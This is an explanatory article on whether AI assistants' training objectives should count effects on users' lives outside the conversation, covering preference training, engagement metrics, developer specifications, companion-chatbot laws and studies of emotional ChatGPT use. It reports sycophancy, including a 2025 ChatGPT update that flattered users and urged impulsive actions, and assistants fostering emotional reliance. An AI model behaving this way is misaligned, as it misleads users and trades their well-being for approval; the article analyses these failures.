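# Should an AI assistant's objective include effects on a user's life outside the conversation?

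## What an assistant's objective counts and what it leaves out

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which first learns from a vast body of text to predict how text continues. Its developer then trains the model further to give useful replies. More than a billion people use such systems every month (Laukkonen, Krier et al., *Positive Alignment*, 2026). Many of their requests now concern private life, such as a quarrel, a hard decision or a habit someone wants to break.

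An assistant's advice can have outside effects, which are changes in the user's life beyond the conversation, such as what they do after closing the chat. The user may never mention these changes to the assistant. Developers mostly work with in-chat signals, meaning anything they can immediately record in or about the conversation, such as a rating, a choice between two replies or a return visit. AI researchers disagree about whether an assistant's objective should also count outside effects.

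Suppose a user asks an assistant every week whether a partner's slow replies to messages mean trouble. Reply A reassures the user that the partner is probably just busy, and reply B suggests asking the partner. Raters give reply A an average of 4.6 out of 5 and reply B 4.1, but nothing records what happens to the relationship. The ratings are invented, but the situation closely follows one that Anderson, Kumar and colleagues describe in *Position* (2026), a conference paper on training assistants for well-being. They worry that weeks of comforting answers, even if no single one is wrong in itself, can put off an honest look at the relationship, and that no test of a single reply penalises this.

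The ratings do not show which reply serves the user better. If the partner is busy, reply A is true and reply B might start a needless argument. But assistants are prone to sycophancy about relationships, meaning that they tend to affirm a user's views or actions when the evidence does not warrant it. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, the developer Anthropic reports that its assistant Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% overall.

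### Three senses of "objective"

An assistant's "objective" can mean the training signal, which is the score that training pushes the model to raise. It can also mean a specification, which is a developer's published statement of how its model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Or it can mean the product metrics a company uses to judge how well its assistant is doing.

A failed update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how far users' approval of an answer can differ from what is good for them. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down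 clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. The figures OpenAI did have looked good, and users seemed to like the update in small A/B tests, where some users get the new version and others the old. A few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' signals, released the update, and began withdrawing it within days.

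A sentence in a specification affects an assistant only to the extent that a developer builds it into training or testing. Lambert (2025), a researcher who has trained many openly released models, writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that how much work developers put into this is a major unknown. A company that works hard at a mediocre specification can end up with a very different assistant from a company that neglects an excellent one.

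Product metrics cover a longer period than a rating does, but they still measure only people's use of the product. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. In BG2Pod's podcast interview *ChatGPT* (2026), Nick Turley, who heads the product, was asked to divide a hundred points among his metrics by importance. He said that no single number could be optimised, then put all his points on long-term retention, meaning whether enough people come back after three months. He thinks this shows that the product is solving their problems. New York Times reporting, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, describes daily and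 weekly return rates as the key measures of success under Turley.

Retention is an easily observed proxy for the outcome that matters, and it fits some uses better than others. Someone who comes back for help with a second tax return probably found the first session useful. The user whose partner is slow to reply also comes back every week, but retention is the same whether last week's answer helped or the worry never went away.

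### How preference training works

Preference training makes a model more likely to give the replies that people prefer in comparisons, or that another model predicts they would prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI established as a standard method in 2022. Developers start with a model that can already answer questions and have it write two replies to the same prompt.

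A judge then chooses between them. The judge may be a paid annotator who follows the company's instructions or an ordinary user who sees two answers side by side. Some interfaces ask for a strength of preference on a five-point or eight-point scale, and others ask for a separate score for each reply. According to Lambert, developers commonly reduce these responses to a binary label. In the example, reply A is labeled "chosen" and reply B "rejected", which leaves out the half-point gap between them.

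At this stage the judge sees the user's message, perhaps some earlier turns of the conversation, and two replies. The judge can't see the partner, the user's friends or what happens the following week. A thoughtful judge can still guess that asking the partner would go better and vote for reply B, and a company can instruct its annotators to think that way. Preference training can therefore take outside effects into account, but only through the judge's predictions, which nobody later checks.

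Next, the developer fits a reward model. This is usually a language model with its final layer replaced so that it gives out a single number, r, for a prompt and a reply. The usual assumption, which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model, is that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The sigmoid function turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If 65 of 100 judges prefer reply A, its best-fitting score is about 0.62 higher than the other reply's. To make the recorded choices as probable as possible, the developer adjusts the reward model to reduce −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each pair.

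The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding a hundred points to both would change no prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, points out that comparisons therefore cannot fix an absolute scale. If both replies in the example left the user worse off than no reply at all, the judges' choices could look exactly as they would if both replies helped, and the reward model would learn the same gap.

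In the last step the language model writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(prompt, reply)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where E is an average over prompts and replies, and the second term is a penalty for straying from the starting model π₀. The number β sets how heavy the penalty is. It guards against strange text written only to please the reward model, and has no connection with the user's later life.

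Reinforcement learning in general can handle delayed consequences. In Lambert's example, a thermostat switches on the heater, the room warms, and the next decision starts from the new temperature. Standard preference training drops this link. One prompt and one reply make up a complete episode, and the reply has no influence on which prompt comes next. If the user is still anxious in the tenth week, that cannot lower the score of a reply given in the first. Later effects are left out because the episode ends with the reply, not because they are discounted, since the standard set-up applies no discount. Developers can model a conversation of several turns as a longer episode, but even that normally ends when the chat does.

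In addition to preference training, developers now reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, and use AI models to judge replies against written principles. These methods reduce the dependence on human ratings but do little to account for later effects on the user, because each judgement still usually concerns a single output.

### When a product metric becomes a training signal

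Some companies have trained chatbots directly on users' behaviour. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes reward models for the chatbot platform Chai. One predicted whether the conversation would continue, and another predicted whether the user would accept a message without asking for a new one. The measure of success was user retention over thirty days.

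*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes models that Meta trained on the heart emoji users can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearted replies went with 8% higher odds of still being active 8 to 14 days after the first day, though people who give hearts may have liked the product more to begin with. In a live test, the model with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its tone became more positive and bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

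Han and colleagues did not train on retention itself, and they warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from a particular reply. Even if they had trained on it, the signal would still have been a record of visits. If a user gave reply A a heart and returned the following Sunday, both would count in reply A's favour.

### The charge of alignment myopia

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, develop this gap into a general criticism of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. They use "alignment myopia" to mean alignment's narrow focus on immediate preferences and its neglect of later consequences. They dispute the assumption that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them and society over time. People's preferences shift with context,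 conflict with one another and lean towards quick satisfaction, so the assumption needs evidence that a rating cannot provide.

They sort the possible consequences into four facets of well-being. In each, a rating is likely to reflect only the early benefit.

| Facet | Benefit at the time | Possible cost of long use |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Less mental effort, faster work, help with missing skills | Weaker critical thinking, recall and expertise |
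| Social health | Advice, practice for hard conversations, company | Weaker social skills, less patience with other people, withdrawal |
| Affective well-being | Relief from distress, support at any hour | Emotional dependence, less tolerance of conflict |
| Identity and agency | Room to explore and disclose without judgement, confidence | Less trust in one's own judgement, reinforced delusions, loss of purpose in work |

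The weekly question about the partner bears on at least three of these. Reassurance brings immediate relief, but over months the user might become less able to tolerate an unanswered message, lose practice at raising awkward subjects, and come to trust the assistant's reading of the relationship over their own. Denton and colleagues also consider what happens to social norms when very many people take their conflicts to a chatbot first.

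The criticism combines two claims that need separate support. The first, that training signals mostly stop at the reply, follows from how preference training works. The second, that people are harmed as a result, is empirical, and the paper supports it with a synthesis of other research, much of it phrased in terms of what may happen. Denton and colleagues also report benefits, including less loneliness among companion users who already have a moderate social network. The fact that training mostly doesn't measure effects beyond the reply does not show whether those effects are good or bad, and in many cases the reply people like is probably also the one that helps them.

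They also write that alignment is only one of many points of intervention, and that the behaviour it encourages is not the only cause of the risks they list. The user in the example has a partner with habits of their own, friends who may offer the same comfort as reply A, and perhaps a long history of anxiety. It is hard to separate the assistant's contribution from these influences, and a better training signal might change the outcome only a little.

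Developers of recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a social media feed, had a similar argument earlier. They first optimised for clicks and likes, found that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests, and turned to "long-term value". But looking further ahead did not by itself change what they counted. Denton and colleagues observe that companies mostly measured long-term value as retention and continued engagement, which can leave problems such as addiction untouched or make them worse.

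### Ways of counting an outside effect

A developer can exclude effects outside the conversation from an assistant's objective. Even Anderson and colleagues accept users' immediate preferences as a reasonable objective for coding, summarising and looking things up. They also set out the case for keeping this objective as the general default, which is that it produces assistants most people find usable, whereas an assistant built around long-term well-being could feel intrusive or moralising. Measuring people's lives is also noisy and puts their privacy at risk.

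A developer can use effects outside the conversation as an evaluation, a constraint or a target. Suppose the developer asks consenting users, a month later, to rate from 0 to 10 how clearly they now see their situation. Call this rating W, and suppose it averages 5 after reply A and 6 after reply B.

An evaluation doesn't change training. The model still learns to give reply A, the developer finds a W of 5, and someone decides whether that is good enough for release. OpenAI did something similar after its failed update, when it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, though those tests measure the model's replies rather than their effects on users' lives.

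With a constraint, the objective is to maximise the rating r subject to W ≥ w, where w is the minimum acceptable value of W. If w is 4, both replies qualify and reply A is chosen for its higher rating. If w is 5.5, only reply B qualifies.

Unlike a floor, a target rewards every increase in W, so a model that already leaves its users at 9 still scores higher by moving them to 10. One such target is r + λW, where λ is the weight on the later outcome. Someone has to choose that weight, and the choice can change which reply is preferred. If the average ratings stand in for r, reply B scores higher once λ exceeds 0.5.

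Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish between steering a system away from harm and steering it towards human flourishing. They favour adding the second aim, because a system that only avoids harm can be safe without particularly benefiting anyone. They grant that harm is easier to measure, and that avoiding it is easier to justify to people with different values. Anderson and colleagues combine the two approaches: they would use follow-up surveys first for evaluation, and for training only after validation, with explicit limits on failures such as unjustified agreement.

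Each of these can apply to everyone by default or only to users who opt in. Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in mode in which the user chooses whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with the user, or a coach that challenges them. The user could overrule the coach or switch it off. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise want users and communities to decide which goals a system pursues on their behalf. A default would reach people who never asked for such guidance, while an opt-in mode could miss people who would benefit from it, since a person who writes every week for reassurance may be among the last to choose the coach.

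## What developers and lawmakers already ask assistants to count

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about how their models should behave, and both companies want the models to consider how a user's life goes after the chat. Lawmakers have also begun to set duties, mostly for companion apps, which are built for an ongoing personal relationship with a chatbot. The companies' documents cover more of a user's life than most of the laws do, but the laws carry penalties.

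### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists five things Claude should attend to when it helps someone: what the person wants right now, the goal behind the request, the standards they would not think to mention, their right to decide about their own life, and their well-being. On well-being, Anthropic asks Claude to give "appropriate weight" to the user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. If a user says their boss will fire them unless their code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

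As written, this is close to a target. "Appropriate weight" corresponds to λ in the formula r + λW, but Anthropic doesn't give λ a value or define W, and leaves both to Claude's judgement in each conversation.

Anthropic also says that Claude should not be sycophantic or try to foster engagement or reliance that is against the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so relying on Claude for it is fine unless they have said they want to get better at programming. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

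Nobody can observe what a user would think on reflection. A user who asks every week about a partner's slow replies might defend the habit today and regret it in six months. Claude has to guess the user's considered view of the habit from what they have written and whatever it can recall from earlier weeks.

Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People go back to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion, and retention figures don't measure the difference. Anthropic also wants people to leave a conversation feeling better off. That is easier to observe, but reply A, the reassuring one, would probably do well on that measure too.

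Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and it describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. It also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. This matters for any limit on harm, because the simplest way for a model to stay within it is to say very little.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two of these bear directly on effects outside the conversation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and supporting agency means strengthening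 people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Because the consequences must be foreseeable, the duty to minimise harm depends on what the model could have predicted, whatever happens later.

OpenAI does not want its model to optimise for immediate approval or to privately decide what someone "really" wants. The passage appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary comparing the new version with the old. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think more slowly. For instance, it can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

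When the user asks about their partner each week, this suggests that GPT should answer the question and mention that a direct conversation might settle the matter. The later effect is then closer to something GPT has a duty to mention than to a target, since GPT would have met that duty even if the user ignored the suggestion and came back the following Sunday.

This guidance may not help much in hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so they give little guidance for situations where the values conflict. He also regrets that OpenAI cut sections it classed as style guidance, which asked the model to love humanity and be curious. He sees the Spec as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's constitution as a description of character.

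Earlier OpenAI texts were more specific about relationships. In October 2025, the company added a section to its Model Spec on respecting real-world ties, to discourage language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In December 2025, *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* introduced principles for users under 18, including one to encourage offline relationships and trusted resources. OpenAI also described break reminders during long sessions and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI that advises it on healthy interactions.

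OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October rewrite, describes the company's commitment to optimise replies for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualifier "non-beneficial" is reasonable, since an hour spent learning algebra can benefit the user. But a count of hours doesn't show which ones were beneficial, so someone has to judge that separately.

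In its 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI argues that its goals align with users' goals because people ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them. But, as with retention, people may also want more of a product that keeps them worried.

### Evidence that training follows the documents

Both companies concede that their models fall short of the texts. In the preface to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document crucial to training and the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. The company promises to report mismatches in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes about its models. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, so a specialised product may follow other rules. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic argues that explaining the reasons for its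 intentions makes good values more likely to develop in training. That is a hypothesis, and the sycophancy figures for relationship conversations suggest that explanation has not yet been enough.

OpenAI also says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a statement quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, gave part of the reason in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*. She explains that a model's behaviour comes from explicit design decisions and from how those decisions generalise, sometimes in unintended ways. For example, ChatGPT apologises more often than its designers meant it to.

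*SpecEval* (2025), an automated audit by outside researchers, breaks a developer's specification into separate statements, generates prompts to test each one, and has language models judge the replies. It found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. Such an audit can detect a flattering reply but not the harm from a reply that complied with every statement and still left the user worse off.

Part of the reason is how developers write the rules. An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) illustrates its principles with sample replies marked as compliant or as violations. When a user says they are thinking of joining the terrorist group ISIS, the compliant reply describes the group plainly and suggests talking to someone they trust. The reply is meant to keep the person out of a violent movement, but a tester can mark only whether it includes the suggestion.

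OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance work in a similar way. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. OpenAI prepared the update with more than 170 mental health experts so that ChatGPT would recognise distress more reliably, respond with care and guide people towards real-world support. OpenAI says the update reduced responses that fall short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80%.

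A companion post that OpenAI published the same day defines emotional reliance as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. In deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the new model behaved as desired 97% of the time, compared with 50% for its predecessor. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future releases. Clinicians who rated replies for the project agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, so experts can disagree even about a single reply.

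This evaluation defines the problem in terms of the user's life, but like the sycophancy tests, it scores the model's words. A reply that warmly recommends calling a sister passes whether or not the user calls her. Nobody has shown that a 65% drop in poor replies reduces users' isolation by any particular amount.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and Character.AI

Other large developers have published less about a user's later life. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app constrain the app's replies. They aim for maximum helpfulness while avoiding outputs that could cause real-world harm or offence, and they list types of output to avoid, such as instructions for self-harm. Microsoft's stated aim is broader. When the company released a new version of its Copilot assistant in October 2025, its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that Microsoft was not chasing engagement or screen time and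 wanted AI that gets people back to their lives, but he gave no measure for that aim.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on leaked internal Meta guidelines for staff and contractors on which chatbot replies were acceptable. The guidelines had permitted romantic conversation with children, but Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta later said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers and to direct them to expert help instead.

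Character.AI, whose users talk with invented personas, took a blunter approach in October 2025, announcing that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. A ban doesn't require judging individual replies, and it is easy to verify if the company can establish users' ages. But it also takes the product away from teenagers who were getting some good from it.

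### What the law requires

The two main American statutes written for AI companions are California's SB 243 and a New York law. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems generally and bans certain kinds of manipulation. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like interactive services in December 2025. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025.

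| Rule | What providers must do | What the duty depends on |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Maintain and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content; refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; report the number of referrals each year from July 2027 | Words in the chat, length of session |
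| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer users to crisis services; tell users at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a human | Words in the chat, length of session |
| EU AI Act, Article 5, applicable since February 2025 | Refrain from manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a person's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | The person's decision and the resulting harm |
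| China's draft measures, December 2025 | Assess users' emotions and dependence and intervene in extreme cases; remind users after two hours of continuous use; have a human take over when a user explicitly threatens suicide | The user's inferred state, length of session |
| FTC inquiry, September 2025 | Seven companies must explain how they measure, test and monitor negative effects on children and teenagers | Evidence the company already holds |

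The two American statutes start from what a user types. This is sensible, since an explicit mention of suicide is urgent and a program can often detect it, but a user who withdraws from friends without mentioning it does not trigger either statute. California's law also covers some harm outside the chat, because a person injured by a violation can sue for damages. The operator's duty concerns its protocol, and the harm matters once someone brings a claim. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

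California's legislators considered stricter chatbot rules than those that became law. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more engagement or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The final law omits this requirement. A separate bill, AB 1064, would have kept companion chatbots from children if the product could foreseeably prioritize validating the child's beliefs over accuracy or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might lead to a total ban for minors.

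Those clauses concerned what a developer optimises for, which the surviving duties mostly leave alone. China's draft does address it, barring providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. The draft also comes closest to requiring measurement of the user, but to comply, a company must continually infer people's emotional condition from private conversations. A provider could meet the requirement with a crude program that sorts conversations into categories, and learn little about anyone's friendships.

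The EU ban depends most clearly on what happens to a person. It covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, so a provider can break it without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But a regulator must show that the system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, that the technique appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, that the person decided differently because of it, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to. All of this would be hard to show for months of mild reassurance. Article 5 also does not require providers to follow users over time, so the evidence may never exist.

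The FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information, which it can do without first alleging that they broke the law. Among other things, it asked how they make money from engagement and how they check for harm before and after release. The orders could bring internal studies to light, but they do not require companies to have done any.

### From the written aim to an observable signal

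Few of these rules would cover the weekly question about the partner. The user never mentions suicide and each session lasts five minutes, so the referral duties and the timers do not apply. OpenAI's reliance test does not apply either, because it checks for attachment to the model and this user is attached to the partner. Anthropic's standard of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection does cover the case, as does OpenAI's concern with overlooked consequences, but neither provision is quantified.

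The numbers that do exist can be hard to interpret. Suppose a company reports to California that it made 10,000 crisis referrals one year and 15,000 the next. More of its users may be in distress, its detection may have improved, or it may have gained customers. Readers cannot tell from the count whether anyone contacted the crisis service or whether the service helped.

For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic asked about 2,000 Claude users how they were doing and studied how their well-being related to their use of AI. How people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used Claude. Well-being was associated with, among other things, how intentional their use was. If these findings hold more widely, a reminder every three hours addresses the amount of use, which is the factor less closely linked to well-being.

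The link does not show that deliberate use makes people better off, since people who are doing well may find it easier to be deliberate. It also doesn't show whether Claude's replies played any part. To find out, Anthropic would have to give two comparable groups of users different versions of Claude and ask both the same questions some weeks later.

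## Studies of emotional use of ChatGPT

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published an experiment of roughly this kind, in which participants used ChatGPT and answered questions about their loneliness and social lives. They paired it with a study of how people already used ChatGPT. Both concern affective use, which means using a chatbot for emotional support, for companionship or to express feelings.

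### Affective use among ordinary and heavy users

To study existing use, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. Press reports gave other figures. For example, Fortune (2025) reported nearly 40 million interactions, which is closer to the roughly 36 million classifications the team ran on those conversations.

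A language model classified the conversations by answering one question at a time with yes, no or unsure. It started with five broad questions, covering loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. A yes to any of these led to related questions from a set of twenty narrower ones, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the assistant had called the user "honey" or "sweetie". The team kept the answers, linked to an internal user number, and did not store the conversations for the study.

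The method protects privacy, but the team had checked the classifiers against only a small set of examples, and the classifiers covered only English. Because they analyze only the chat, they can detect that someone writes about feeling lonely, but not whether that person sees friends less often than three months ago.

The team compared two groups who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud in real time. "Power users" had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the mode on at least one day, and the other group was a random sample of voice users. Power users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and some classifiers more than twice as often.

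Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English and found that affective use was rare for most of them. Most classifiers flagged almost none of the conversations of most users, often fewer than 1%. Only the top tenth had conversations flagged regularly, and for a few people more than half were flagged. Because the team selected these users for heavy use, the figures don't show what share of all ChatGPT users lean on it emotionally, though that share is probably smaller than in this group.

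Because of this concentration, an average can hide effects outside the conversation. Suppose W, the follow-up rating from 0 to 10 in the earlier example, falls by three points for 1% of users and stays the same for everyone else. The average falls by 0.03, which a developer would reasonably treat as noise. A floor on the average would not protect those users, so the heaviest users would need a separate floor.

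Phang and colleagues also followed power users over time. For most of those with at least 14 days of use, the share of conversations with emotional content stayed level or declined, but it rose for a small group. The researchers could not tell from the data whether using ChatGPT or events in these people's lives had caused the rise.

A pop-up survey in November 2024 received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. The team could compare survey answers with classifier results for around 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, so the classifier results partly match users' own accounts. But people chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only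 on the website, while the voice mode was at first available only on phones.

### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which covered 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT, then running on the model GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

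The team randomly assigned each person to one of three modes and one of three kinds of conversation, for nine combinations of about 109 people each. The modes were text, a neutral and professional voice, and an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. The personal group received daily prompts, such as to reflect on what they were most grateful for. The non-personal group received prompts on topics such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the open-ended group talked about whatever they liked.

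Standard questionnaires measured four outcomes:

| Outcome | What it covers | Scale | First average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling alone or isolated | 1 to 4 | 2.22 |
| Socialisation | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence | Distress when apart from the chatbot, feeling a need for it | 1 to 5 | 1.45 |
| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences | 1 to 5 | 1.20 |

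Changes in loneliness and socialisation are both effects outside the conversation. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so they would have missed any increase in the first few days.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, emphasized the chatbot's design. After adjusting for time spent, it reported that people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. The coefficients for loneliness were small, at −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one, and the advantage faded among people who talked for longer. Personal conversation was associated with slightly more loneliness (0.03) but less dependence (−0.06) than open-ended conversation. A joint summary from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI also emphasized design, describing voice as better for well-being in brief use and worse in prolonged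 daily use.

The October 2025 revision found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation significantly affected loneliness or socialising, and the small effects of personal conversation were no longer significant once the team corrected for the number of comparisons. Without this correction, twenty independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false positive on average. The revision focuses mainly on the people who chose to use ChatGPT more.

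Another reason to distrust the March results on voice is that the analysis held daily time constant, even though the assigned mode had itself changed daily time. People with text spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day, those with the neutral voice 5.56 and those with the engaging voice 6.16. Someone who spent six minutes a day was therefore an unusually keen user if assigned text, but a typical one if assigned the engaging voice. Comparing people with the same daily time means comparing different kinds of users, even though random assignment had made the groups alike.

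The null result has two limitations. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, and none reached an average of 28, so the trial included few people like the heaviest users in the platform data. Also, only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. If a dull or irritating version drove away particular kinds of people, the remaining groups were less comparable than the original ones.

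### Heavier use and loneliness

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT had worse results on all four measures. In the March analysis, which adjusted for people's starting scores, the coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialisation, 0.10 for emotional dependence and 0.04 for problematic use. A positive coefficient means heavier users scored higher at the end. All four were highly statistically significant, but the relationship was weak. Phang and colleagues report a simple correlation of −0.217 between time spent and the change in socialisation, so time accounts for less than 5% of the variation in that change.

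Headlines focused on this finding. Fortune wrote that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier. But in a press report reproduced by MIT Media Lab as *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang was wary of readers concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

Her caution is justified, because the team assigned the mode and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. People who choose to talk longer may differ from others in many ways. The two studies together show how such choices can mislead. On the platform, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations. In the trial, which assigned voice or text at random, ChatGPT's messages showed more emotional cues in text than in either voice mode. From this difference, Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend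 to pick voice.

Loneliness could work in the same way. People who began the trial with less social contact used ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. Adjusting for starting scores accounts for much of that difference, but not for what happens during the month. If a participant's partner moves out in the second week, the participant may see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more. The two would then be correlated in the data even if the chatbot had no effect. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a twelve-month study of social chatbot use, suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may also influence each other.

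The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Across all conditions, participants were a little less lonely and socialised a little less by the end of the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The design can show whether one version of ChatGPT is better than another, but not whether any version is better than none. If all nine combinations had helped people equally, or harmed them equally, the comparison would look the same. Preference training has the same limitation, because it compares responses only with each other.

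### AI use and depressive symptoms

Later surveys cover far more people but also have difficulty establishing cause. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI at least daily. The survey measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores how often a person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks, for a total from 0 to 27.

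After adjustment for age, income, education and similar factors, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it. Those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher, so the association did not grow with the heaviest use. Daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The link was clearest among people aged 25 to 64, and social media use did not explain it.

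A point on this scale is a modest difference. Researchers commonly treat about 3.3 points as the smallest change that matters clinically, according to *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026). In that small trial, depressive symptoms fell by 2.7 points among people who used an AI therapy program and by 2.5 points among those who used ChatGPT. Symptoms often ease with time, so these falls don't by themselves show that either program helped, but they are some evidence against the idea that talking to a chatbot generally makes people more depressed.

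Perlis and colleagues state that their results are equally consistent with AI use causing depressive symptoms, symptoms leading people to use AI, and neither causing the other. They found that personal use was associated with more symptoms, while use for work or school was not. This fits the worry about affective use, although "personal" use also includes things like finding recipes and planning holidays.

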